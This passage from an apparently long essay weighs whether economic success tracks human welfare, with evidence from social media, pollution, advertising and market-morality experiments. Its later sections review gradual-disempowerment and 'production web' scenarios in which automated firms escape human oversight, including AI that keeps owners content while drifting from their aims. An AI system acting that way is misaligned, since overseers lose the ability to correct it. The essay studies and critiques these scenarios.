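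The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and people who love a platform may be less willing to risk a month without it. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. All the users in the final sample were students, and about seven in ten were women.

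To test whether the students simply disliked technology companies, or wanted their classmates to look up from their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues asked other students the same questions about map apps. These students put a positive value on the apps' existence as well as on their own access, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without the apps.

The evidence is less uniform than the averages suggest. The median TikTok user would have given up about $10 for everyone to leave the platform, but the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept everyone leaving. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they preferred a world without it, while 60% would have given up money for a shared four-week break. Many of them may want a break from TikTok without wanting it gone permanently.

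In *Product market traps in social media*, a follow-up for policymakers, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call for research on the wider population, including older people, who may care less about missing out. They cite a separate survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several widely used platforms had never been invented. That agrees with their own result, but the survey's respondents had no money at stake.

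In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stop using it for four weeks. The median user had asked for about $100 to do so, yet those who stopped became slightly more satisfied with their lives. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) discusses this result alongside the student experiment and concludes that many users know the platforms make their lives worse. It also argues that willingness to pay and measured wellbeing are both flawed guides to the effects of social media. Someone might reasonably accept a little more anxiety to keep up with the news or with old friends.

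### Profit from making it worse to stay out

The trap changes a profit-seeking firm's incentives. Demand for a platform depends on the difference between u(1, X) and u(0, X), so the firm can attract users either by improving life on the platform or by making life off it worse. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and that iPhones show messages from other phones in green bubbles instead of blue, which some teenagers find embarrassing. Such features can increase sales without giving users anything they value for its own sake. Competition might not remove them, because a rival could gain customers the same way.

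The problem may extend beyond social media. A 2023 draft of Bursztyn and colleagues' paper reports a survey of American consumers about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Among those who had bought such goods for themselves, 44% said they would prefer a world without the brands, as did 69% of those who owned none. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to give anything up. Their answers do fit Easterlin's suggestion that people care about how their possessions compare with other people's.

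### Why a high correlation can hide large losses

Jones and Klenow's correlation of 0.98 is compatible with all of this. The richest countries in their comparison have dozens of times the income of the poorest, so a loss of a few per cent is hard to see across that range. When Muller and colleagues studied coal-fired power, it made up only about a quarter of 1% of American output. It caused damage worth twice its value added, including a great many deaths. Subtracting that damage lowers the national total by about half a per cent, which would hardly move the United States on a chart of countries.

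A correlation also can't detect losses that every country shares. If air pollution and social media reduced welfare by 10% everywhere, richer countries would still be better off than poorer ones by the same proportions, and the correlation would not change. To find such a loss, researchers have to compare the world with one without the product, as the third set of questions asked students to do.

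The tie therefore varies by domain, and by which measure of success we use:

| Domain | Tie between success and welfare | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head across countries | strong | correlation of 0.98, with a median gap of 35% |
| Productivity and the benefit to buyers | strong | innovators keep about 2% of the gains |
| Use of map apps by students | strong | students value their existence as well as access |
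| Long-run growth and life satisfaction | weak or disputed | Easterlin and O'Connor against Stevenson and Wolfers |
| Use of Instagram by students | weak | 46% of users would give up money for everyone to leave |
| Use of TikTok by students | reversed on average | users want $55 to leave alone but would give up $24 for everyone to leave |
| Output of American coal-fired power | probably reversed at the margin | pollution damage of 0.8 to 5.6 times value added |

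## Whether markets change the values of the people in them

Economists who ask how much money a student would accept to give up TikTok, or who add up the value of what people buy, take people's wants as given. If the economy helped produce those wants, satisfying them is weaker evidence that the economy serves people well.

Suppose the games firms in the medicine economy run an advertising campaign that leads Ann to cut her spending on medicine from 20% of her income to 10%. Total output moves from 27 doses and 73 games to 18 and 82, and Ann's basket changes from 18 doses and 72 games to 9 and 81. Each basket is better than the other by the utility function Ann had when she bought it. The first welfare theorem takes everyone's preferences as fixed, so both outcomes are Pareto efficient by its standard, and we can't use it to judge whether the campaign did Ann any good.

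### Wants that production creates

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich economies routinely creates the wants it satisfies. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. We would applaud the effort to find him the goods, however odd the passion. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that we cannot defend production on the ground that it satisfies wants if production created those wants.

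Galbraith thought production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and firms use advertising to make people want new products. A hungry man wants food without seeing an advertisement for it, so Galbraith inferred that wants which depend on advertising are not very urgent. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher, because they may just have more wants to satisfy.

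In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted that production creates many of our wants but denied that those wants therefore have little value. He thought that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn all the others from people around us. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. He argued that if a want had little value because production had created it, then literature and all the other arts would have little value.

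Hayek also thought Galbraith had blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Each producer tries to win customers over, but so do its rivals, and the example of other consumers has more effect than any single producer. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what people want.

The evidence on advertising partly supports Hayek. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), a survey of how economic institutions shape what people want, cites a 1955 study by Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands. But Galbraith thought production creates wants partly through people copying each other's purchases. Rival advertisers also don't cancel each other out entirely. Carmakers promote different cars, but they all encourage families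 to buy one, and hardly anyone pays for advertisements that encourage people to visit a sick father. Firms can therefore collectively push tastes towards things that someone can sell, without any one firm being in control.

Hayek is right that we can't judge a taste by where it came from. Most people who learnt to enjoy Jane Austen are glad they did, whereas many smokers wish they had never started. Both groups acquired their tastes from others. The difference is whether they would choose to keep the taste, knowing how they came by it.

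### How an institution could change what people want

Suppose a hospital starts paying its nurses per patient, and one nurse stops chatting with her patients. If she starts again when she moves to a hospital that pays a salary, the scheme changed only her behaviour. It changed her values if she now finds chatting a waste of time wherever she works. She might be glad to have become more efficient or sorry to have become colder, so she may not endorse even a lasting change in her values.

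Bowles separates behaviour from preferences in the same way. A preference has to explain what people do outside the institution in which they acquired it. He describes five ways in which markets and other institutions might affect preferences:

- people may choose differently from the same options when they meet them in a market
- payment may weaken the wish to do something for its own sake
- a reputation for decency pays less where people deal with each other only once, so norms of decency may fade
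- the habits people learn from their tasks at work may carry over into the rest of their lives
- markets may change how parents and schools bring up children.

He admits that few of these have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic, and much of the evidence concerns behaviour. For example, people in laboratory markets quickly reach the outcome expected of purely self-interested people, but in bargaining games they often do not. The same person may be capable of both kinds of response and use whichever seems to fit the situation.

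Payments have mixed effects too. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives commonly weaken people's concern for others but can also strengthen it. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* reports that modest payments raised COVID-19 vaccination rates in Sweden, but that incentives had negative effects on vaccine-hesitant people in an American trial.

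The best evidence of a change that carries over to other parts of life comes from a 1965 experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke. They gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours, without mentioning family or way of life, and found that the tasks changed people's attitudes to both. Bowles points out that nobody knows how long such changes last once people leave the setting that produced them.

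Over a lifetime the influence may be much larger. Robert Edgerton found in 1971 that herders valued independence more than farmers did. But farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, so people's values seem to depend on how those around them make a living as well as on their own work. The tribes were not market societies, so the finding supports only the general idea that economic life shapes values.

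Bowles also offers a model of how an institution could have a lasting effect. Suppose a share p of the traders in a town are honest and the rest cheat, and newcomers copy partly what pays and partly what is common. The shares stop changing when

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = the extra payoff from cheating.

Here α is the weight that newcomers give to conformity, σ is the strength of its pull, and k is the share of honest traders at which it pulls neither way. If α and k are ½ and σ is 1, the left side is p − 0.5. Suppose cheats earn 2p − 1.3 more than honest traders, an advantage that grows with p because cheating works best on trusting people. Then 80% of traders are honest, even though cheats earn more. If the town moves to anonymous trading and this raises the payoff from cheating by 0.1, the honest share falls to 70%.

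Nobody in the model intends that change, and the traders might all have preferred the old arrangement. Bowles describes such cases as a kind of market failure, because no contract covers how people acquire traits that help or harm strangers, such as generosity or a taste for smoking. He thought in 1998 that the models were already more developed than the evidence for them, and economists have developed the theory a great deal since, according to Bisin and Verdier (2023).

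### Fairer offers where people trade more

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Bowles, the economist Ernst Fehr and others ran bargaining games in 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. In one of these, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Offers tended to be fairer in societies that were more integrated into markets, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trading made people selfish. Henrich and another group of co-authors reported a similar pattern in 2010.

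The 2010 evidence is a serious problem for the view that markets simply corrupt people, but *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) describes it as correlational. Trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade. People who buy food from strangers every week may also have learnt what counts as a decent offer in a deal over money, without becoming any kinder to their neighbours.

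### A mouse for ten euros

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested cause and effect directly by giving people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas. The researchers carried out the participants' decisions, and bought and looked after the mice they saved.

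Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, each with a buyer and a seller. The seller's instructions described the life of a mouse as "entrusted to your care". If the pair agreed on how to split €20, they kept the money and the mouse died; otherwise they got nothing and the mouse lived. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes a third group, which traded in a larger market.

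| | Share willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less |
|---|---|
| People deciding alone (124 people) | 46% |
| Sellers who each faced one buyer (36 sellers) | 72% |
| Sellers in a market of nine sellers and seven buyers | 76% |

Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values compared with the preferences people state on their own. Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results support the opposite conclusion.

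Bartling and colleagues found a more specific problem, which is that a seller who wavered had ten chances to count as willing, whereas a person who decided alone had one. The pairs bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price that seller would accept in any round.

To separate the effect of the market from that of repetition, Bartling and colleagues ran experiments in Zurich with both, with either one alone, and with neither. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, or leave the money and have the researchers donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, pairs bargained over how to split the 20 francs. In the versions without a market, one person decided which splits to accept and the other had no say. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected others to call taking the money inappropriate, so the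 choice had moral weight.

| Share willing to take 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round without a market to ten rounds with one, as Falk and Szech did, gives a gap of 33 percentage points, nearly all of which comes from the repetition. With ten rounds in both cases, the gap is 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. If each person's median answer is used instead of the lowest, the gap shrinks to half a point (57.1% without a market and 56.6% with one).

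The decisions of people who chose ten times without a market help explain the effect of repetition. About 40% of these people gave the same answer every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than those who decided only once. Among those whose answers varied, 89% were willing to take 10 francs or less in their least moral choice, but only 42% were in their most moral choice. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good decision as permission for a worse one, although they did not design the experiment to test this.

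Their result undermines Falk and Szech's conclusion but doesn't show that markets are harmless. With about 100 people in each ten-round group, the data are compatible with anything from a harmful market effect of about 17 points to an improvement of about 7. Bartling and colleagues say only that we know less about markets and morals than people had thought.

There is also evidence that people bring some of their values into the market. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up laboratory markets where firms could make a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that didn't. The harmless product settled at roughly 45% of sales, even after many rounds, whereas the standard prediction is that only the cheap one will sell. More than half of purchases still harmed a third party.

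### Forty-five tests of competition

An experiment's result can depend as much on the details of its design as on the question it tests. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Competition and moral behavior* by inviting research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They drew 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. A total of 18,123 people took part, about 400 for each design.

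The experiments varied a lot in design. One team paid people 10p for every puzzle they claimed to have solved and measured how much they exaggerated. In the competitive version, anyone who claimed more than a randomly chosen rival got another 70p. Another team offered £10 to whoever in a group of 25 completed the most of a dull task, then asked everyone how much of 50p they would give to charity.

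On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. When Huber and colleagues analysed every design in the same way, the effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). The teams' own analyses gave −0.085 (−0.147 to −0.022). If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect this size means a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

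The effect varied much more between designs than sampling error could explain. Even with unlimited participants, the results of different designs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If those results followed a bell curve, roughly three designs in ten would find that competition improved behaviour. Huber and colleagues expect a single design of the size they ran to give a result anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308. A single experiment, whether it involves mice or leprosy patients, is therefore a poor guide to the effects of competition in general.

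Even the small average may be an overestimate. Huber and colleagues found evidence of harm only in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality. In four designs, people dropped out of the competitive and non-competitive versions at different rates, and without those designs the effect shrinks to about −0.065.

### From behaviour to values

In 26 of the 45 designs, people's moral choices affected their chance of winning. Someone who lies more when lying helps them win may have the same values as before. The donation test comes closer to measuring values, because giving to charity could no longer affect who won. But it took place moments after the contest, among strangers online, so it can't show whether anyone was less generous the following week.

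The experiments show only that a short spell of bargaining or competition changes people's behaviour slightly on average, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the set-up. They can't measure the effect of living in a market society, because almost all the participants, including those in the control groups, already lived in one. Henrich's comparisons cover much longer exposure, but they don't identify the cause of the differences they found. So neither the claim that markets steadily corrupt people nor the older hope that trade makes them virtuous has been proven.

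Evidence about which acquired values people endorse is even scarcer. The TikTok study is one of the few that come close to providing it. Many TikTok users in the study had learnt to want something they would rather be rid of, which is the kind of case Galbraith needed to support his argument. But students were mostly glad to have learnt to want map apps.

Asking people to reflect helps, but the society that formed them still shapes their reflection. A farmer raised among Edgerton's herders might well approve of his independence, while his cousin in a farming tribe might just as sincerely approve of caring less about it.

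## Human labour and spending as the link to human values

People's values influence what firms produce mainly when those people have money to spend. Cal, who had no labour to sell, had no influence on the mix of medicine and games. Most people earn most of what they spend, so they might end up in Cal's position if machines could do all the work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry from the economy to culture and the state. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over all three as AI replaces them, without any machine seizing power. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and applies the word to institutions as well as to AI.

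In their account, institutions stay fairly well aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing an employer they approve of. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that institutions need people to function. A chemical company that wants to dump waste in a river needs a lorry driver, who may refuse or call a newspaper. A dictator needs soldiers and taxpayers, so he can't let too many of his subjects starve. This second kind of protection is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

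The argument has six premises, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it | observed, with many exceptions |
| They do so through people's deliberate choices and because they depend on people's work and thought | the choices are observed; the effect of dependence is mostly inferred |
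| If they depend on people less, they may serve people less | forecast, with some support from oil states |
| Where they already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | forecast, with early support from small experiments such as El and Zou's |
| Failures in one system make the others worse | observed on a small scale, as when companies lobby; forecast on a large one |
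| Together, such failures would probably leave people unable to influence their future, and perhaps unable to survive | forecast |

### Wages and spending so far

Kulveit and colleagues support the link between work and spending with two US figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share they describe as remarkably stable for more than a century.

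The first figure still holds, since consumer spending was about 68% of GDP in 2025. The second looks less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share in non-farm businesses was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. It fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. Measures that cover the whole economy show a smaller fall.

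AI can explain little of this fall, because most of it came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before companies used language models. Economists have blamed competition from imports, cheaper machinery and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees.

So far, consumer spending has risen as a share of GDP, from about 60% in the 1960s, while labour's share of income has fallen. This is a difficulty for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a falling labour share to reduce what households can buy unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Besides wages, households receive dividends, rent and government payments. Government payments grew from about 8% of Americans' personal income in 1970 to about 18% in 2022.

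Household spending can therefore withstand a moderate fall in labour's share of income. A fall to zero would be much harder to absorb, because governments now raise most of their money by taxing people's earnings and spending. Total consumer spending may also stay the same when income moves from a laid-off clerk to a shareholder, even as production shifts towards what the shareholder wants.

Wages may give no warning of a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise, then crash before machines can do everything. Suppose making a chair takes cutting and finishing. If a machine does the cutting almost for free, chairs get cheaper, people buy more of them and firms may pay more for finishers. But once another machine can finish chairs for 50p an hour, no firm will pay a person more than that for the same work. Rising wages are therefore compatible with both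 the forecast and its opposite, so the forecast is hard to test in advance.

Some economists reply that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because it would be most profitable to use machines where their advantage was greatest and leave the other work to people. This is right as long as machines are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people could live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover the cost of their feed.

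### Keeping the job but not the judgement

People's work might also stop expressing their values before it stops earning them money. The lorry driver protects the river only if he makes up his own mind. If he follows an AI assistant's advice without thinking, the company still employs a person, but he may no longer protect the river.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Software rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorting reality, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where some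 users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so competition for satisfied users might not remove the problem. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

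Sharma and colleagues connect this with gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but express their members' values poorly, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The study rates single conversations on a consumer product and mostly measures the potential for harm rather than harm itself, so it doesn't test this idea.

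### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich overall.

Growth alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while people's share of spending falls from 70% to 5%, and the owners of data centres bid up land rents.

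| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 10,000 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 5% |
| People's spending | 70 | 500 |
| Rent of one field | 1 | 100 |
| Fields people could rent with all their money | 70 | 5 |

People could buy about seven times as much of anything whose price hadn't changed. If cheap computing kept the price of films and games down, they might have more entertainment than ever. But they could rent only a fourteenth as much land as before, so food might become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one route to absolute disempowerment. In another, suppliers gradually stop making goods that people need, such as farm machinery or water pipes, because selling to machines is more profitable.

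If people owned the fields, however, they would receive the higher rent, so the same hundredfold rise could make them richer instead of hungrier.

### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) describes how an economy might lose its link to human values one company at a time. His example is a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The firm exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money for something else. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its batteries help a mother drive her child to football practice.

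Then an algorithm replaces the firm's inventor, robots replace its workers and a program replaces its chief executive. Each change raises profit. An investment fund run by software buys the shares, and the firm starts making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and so appear to grow, without benefiting anyone.

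Alexander gives a simple model of how such an economy could sustain itself. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. If a robot takes a tonne of steel to build and yields three tonnes before it wears out, one tonne becomes three, then nine, and about 59,000 after ten rounds, whether or not any person wants steel.

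But the loop also needs ore, land and a power station, and unless the owners of these want robots too, the two companies have to sell something to the rest of the economy to pay them. Alexander's real-life example of an accidental loop needed no such inputs. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used software to set the price of a book about fly genetics. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price just below its rival's. The price rose by about 27% each round until it passed $20 million. Nobody bought the book at that price, so the loop used up no paper or labour.

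Alexander thinks firms would mostly stay linked to people. The first firms must sell to people because there are no other buyers. Later firms can sell to those firms, but every chain of sales should still end with a human customer. He also expects people to be the ultimate stockholders, since even a fund owned by another fund must at some point have received its money from a person. An automated charity that a philanthropist set up to fund mathematical research forever would influence the economy only in proportion to its money.

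He doubts that the future will look like his scenario, because he expects a superintelligent system to transform the world before companies can build a whole economy around such systems. He uses the scenario to explore what competition could do under certain assumptions.

### Drift through a hundred layers

Alexander still worries about long chains of firms. If each firm serves the next slightly imperfectly, a firm a hundred steps from any human customer might be doing something no human customer wants. He mentions a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure whose needs they would serve.

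We can put illustrative numbers on this. If each of 100 layers keeps 99% of the purpose of the one before, the share that remains is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. The result depends on how the errors combine. If we picture each firm's purpose as a direction, as Braganza did with proxies, keeping 99% means turning by about 8 degrees. A hundred unrelated turns in many different dimensions leave about 37% on average. Eleven turns the same way leave almost nothing, because the last firm is working at nearly a right angle to the first. Turns that cancel out do no lasting damage.

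Real chains are also much shorter. In 2012 the economist Pol Antràs and colleagues estimated that American industries are, on average, about two stages of production away from final buyers, and that even petrochemicals, the most distant, are fewer than five stages away. If each layer retains 99%, five layers retain 95%. An automated economy might have longer chains, but nobody has shown that it would.

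The calculation also leaves out prices, which link even the company that makes ethylene to the people who buy food boxes. A mistake that reduces sales to the final customer costs every firm up the chain money, so each has a reason to correct it. Mistakes that don't affect sales, such as pollution or a harm that customers don't notice, are the most likely to build up.

### Processes that run whoever takes part

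Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives a more general account of how an economy could escape human control. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of who carries out each step.

Critch's everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people lead at different times, so it is also agnostic about who does what. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. The walk passes Flint's recovery test. Like Flint, Critch doesn't require the process to have a mind, and he prefers not to treat such processes as agents.

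He applies the idea to a "production web". In the first version of the story, companies buy software that helps managers, and it soon does most of the managing. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they no longer need outside suppliers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes antitrust cases hard to bring, since American courts look mostly at harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are dangerous, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and humanity dies out.

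In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the others relax their rules to keep up. All three versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. If one company goes back to human managers, a faster rival takes its customers and automation continues.

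The thermostat is a plausible mechanism, but Critch's stories aren't evidence of how strong it is. They all end the same way because he wrote them to illustrate a process with a fixed outcome. Competition that lets the least productive plants in Syverson's data survive may also let firms keep human managers.

Critch argues that making each company's software safer may not be enough if the pressure stays the same, so he also wants ways to reduce that pressure. This conclusion doesn't depend on extinction being likely. He adds that some robust processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which private regulators compete to provide oversight.

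### Where the harm enters

Several readers of the post objected that Critch hadn't explained why shareholders fare so badly. A company that did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as cheaply as possible, but it would then give them the proceeds. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food for its owners as other companies worked to secure electricity for their factories. A company that pursued production for its own sake would have failed its owners. On this view, the story contains an ordinary failure to make software do what its users want, and the obvious remedy is better software.

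Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that companies would give some of it up under pressure. Suppose a program runs a company and regularly checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without them. It may do so even after the program warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but no board wants to be the only one that does. The harm comes from the boards' failure to reach an agreement, even though each program follows its instructions.

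The objectors replied that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misaligned AI. They also thought that looking after people would cost an automated company very little. After both sides had explained their positions, they disagreed more about how much human oversight would cost than about what could go wrong.

It matters a great deal how much oversight holds a company back. Suppose an unsupervised company grows by 10% a year. If board meetings reduce a rival's growth to 9%, the rival will be about 9% smaller after ten years and will probably survive. If they halve its growth to 5%, it will be more than a third smaller. If customers expect an answer within seconds and the board takes a week, the rival may lose all of them. Nobody yet has good measurements of how much oversight holds back a heavily automated company.

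One of the objectors also argued that a handful of governments could impose a slowdown if their AI advisers warned them of a catastrophe, because a few powerful countries can bargain more easily than thousands of boards. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually lose control of their technology this century, until humanity died out. The estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

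A similar dispute followed the publication of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One defender imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the second adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, people lose control. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and pointed out that shareholders and directors who want to keep their own power can insist on it without coordinating with anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would displace every powerful person, but it is much less reassuring for people who have no shares or board seat.

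Companies can also do exactly what their shareholders ask and still harm those shareholders in other ways. Someone who owns shares in a factory may receive £100 in dividends and suffer £1,000 worth of lung damage from its smoke. If she owns only a tiny part of the company, the other owners gain by ignoring that damage.

### Ownership in place of work

If people stopped earning wages, they might keep their influence as owners. The best case for this is McAllester's lamp economy, where nobody works and the owners of the copper receive everything that consumers spend. More generally, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, payments to the owners of labour, machines, land and materials add up to the value of what firms produce. If labour's share falls to zero, the other owners together receive all the income. As long as those owners are people, their spending still determines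 what firms make.

The main historical argument against relying on this is the decline of Britain's landed aristocracy. In the eighteenth century, a small number of families owned most of the land, then the most important form of capital, and dominated Parliament. Within two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, even though they had seemed very well placed to own the new industries of the industrial revolution.

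According to the argument, this could happen to humanity as a whole for several reasons. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and the best returns often go to young companies that outsiders can't easily invest in. Existing owners also don't know what their property is worth in its new use. Suppose a field earns £100 a year as a farm but would be worth £1,000 a year as the site of a factory. A landlord who knows only farming might gladly let it for £150, which leaves £850 for the industrialist. Even small losses of this kind add up. If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they have lost half of it after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, they have less than 1% of it left after seven. Finally, managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do and can often run it as they like.

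This is a strong argument that today's owners will lose ground to later ones, but it gives less reason to expect people to lose ground to machines, because the wealth the aristocracy lost went to other people. Wealth could leave human ownership entirely only if software could own property, and the law currently treats software as something people own. However, in 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that some American state laws would let a program control a company with no human members, though other lawyers have disputed this. Banning such arrangements would close the most direct route to software ownership of wealth, but managers, human or artificial, could still run companies against their owners' wishes.

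The aristocracy also declined more in relative than in absolute terms. Many landowners stayed rich, and the Grosvenor family became far richer when London spread over fields it owned on the city's edge. The argument is compatible with people living much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

A more immediate problem is that most people own very little. The poorer half of American households hold about 1% of the shares that households own. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, spending would still be linked to human values, but only to those of people with large investments.

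Public ownership could spread the income more widely. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But oil has also allowed governments to neglect their people. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after it struck oil in the 1990s, while most of its population remained poor. Its rulers could pay their soldiers and officials from oil revenue, so they didn't need a healthy or educated workforce to tax.

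These cases support Kulveit and colleagues' premise that a state that needs its people less may serve them less, but they also show that this isn't inevitable. Norway was a well-established democracy with strong courts before it found oil. Ownership can therefore replace work as a link to human values if people can enforce their claims. Enforcement depends on the state, and a state that drew its revenue from automated companies would also need its citizens less.

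### Opposition along the way

People who could see that they were losing influence would probably do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios mostly leave this out. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that counteracts it. In both scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

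He proposes several mechanisms that could change the path. People act on their interpretation of events, so a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could cause a political crisis before AI takes many jobs, just as savers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can cause a bank run that makes it fail. Movements for and against AI may form, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. Some people may grow attached to AI companions, while others may reject AI because they feel pushed into using it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by its arrival.

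His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from automation to use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken attempts to protect people's economic power. But they assert this more than they demonstrate it, and Jedlička is right that the outcome of such a conflict is open. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely, but they don't in themselves make a good outcome more likely, since a society in conflict over AI could also end up in a war or a dictatorship.

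Workers have already won some of these conflicts. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and gained limits on how studios can use AI. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, partly over automation. Their next contract restricts automated machinery at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports.

Both groups won because their employers needed them. Ships waited at anchor while the dockworkers were on strike, which wouldn't have happened at a fully automated port. The strikes therefore support both Jedlička's claim that people resist and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people's power depends on their work. The dockworkers' contract runs until September 2030, and the negotiations over the next one will show how much the ports still need them.

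## Whether long-run competition wears human values away

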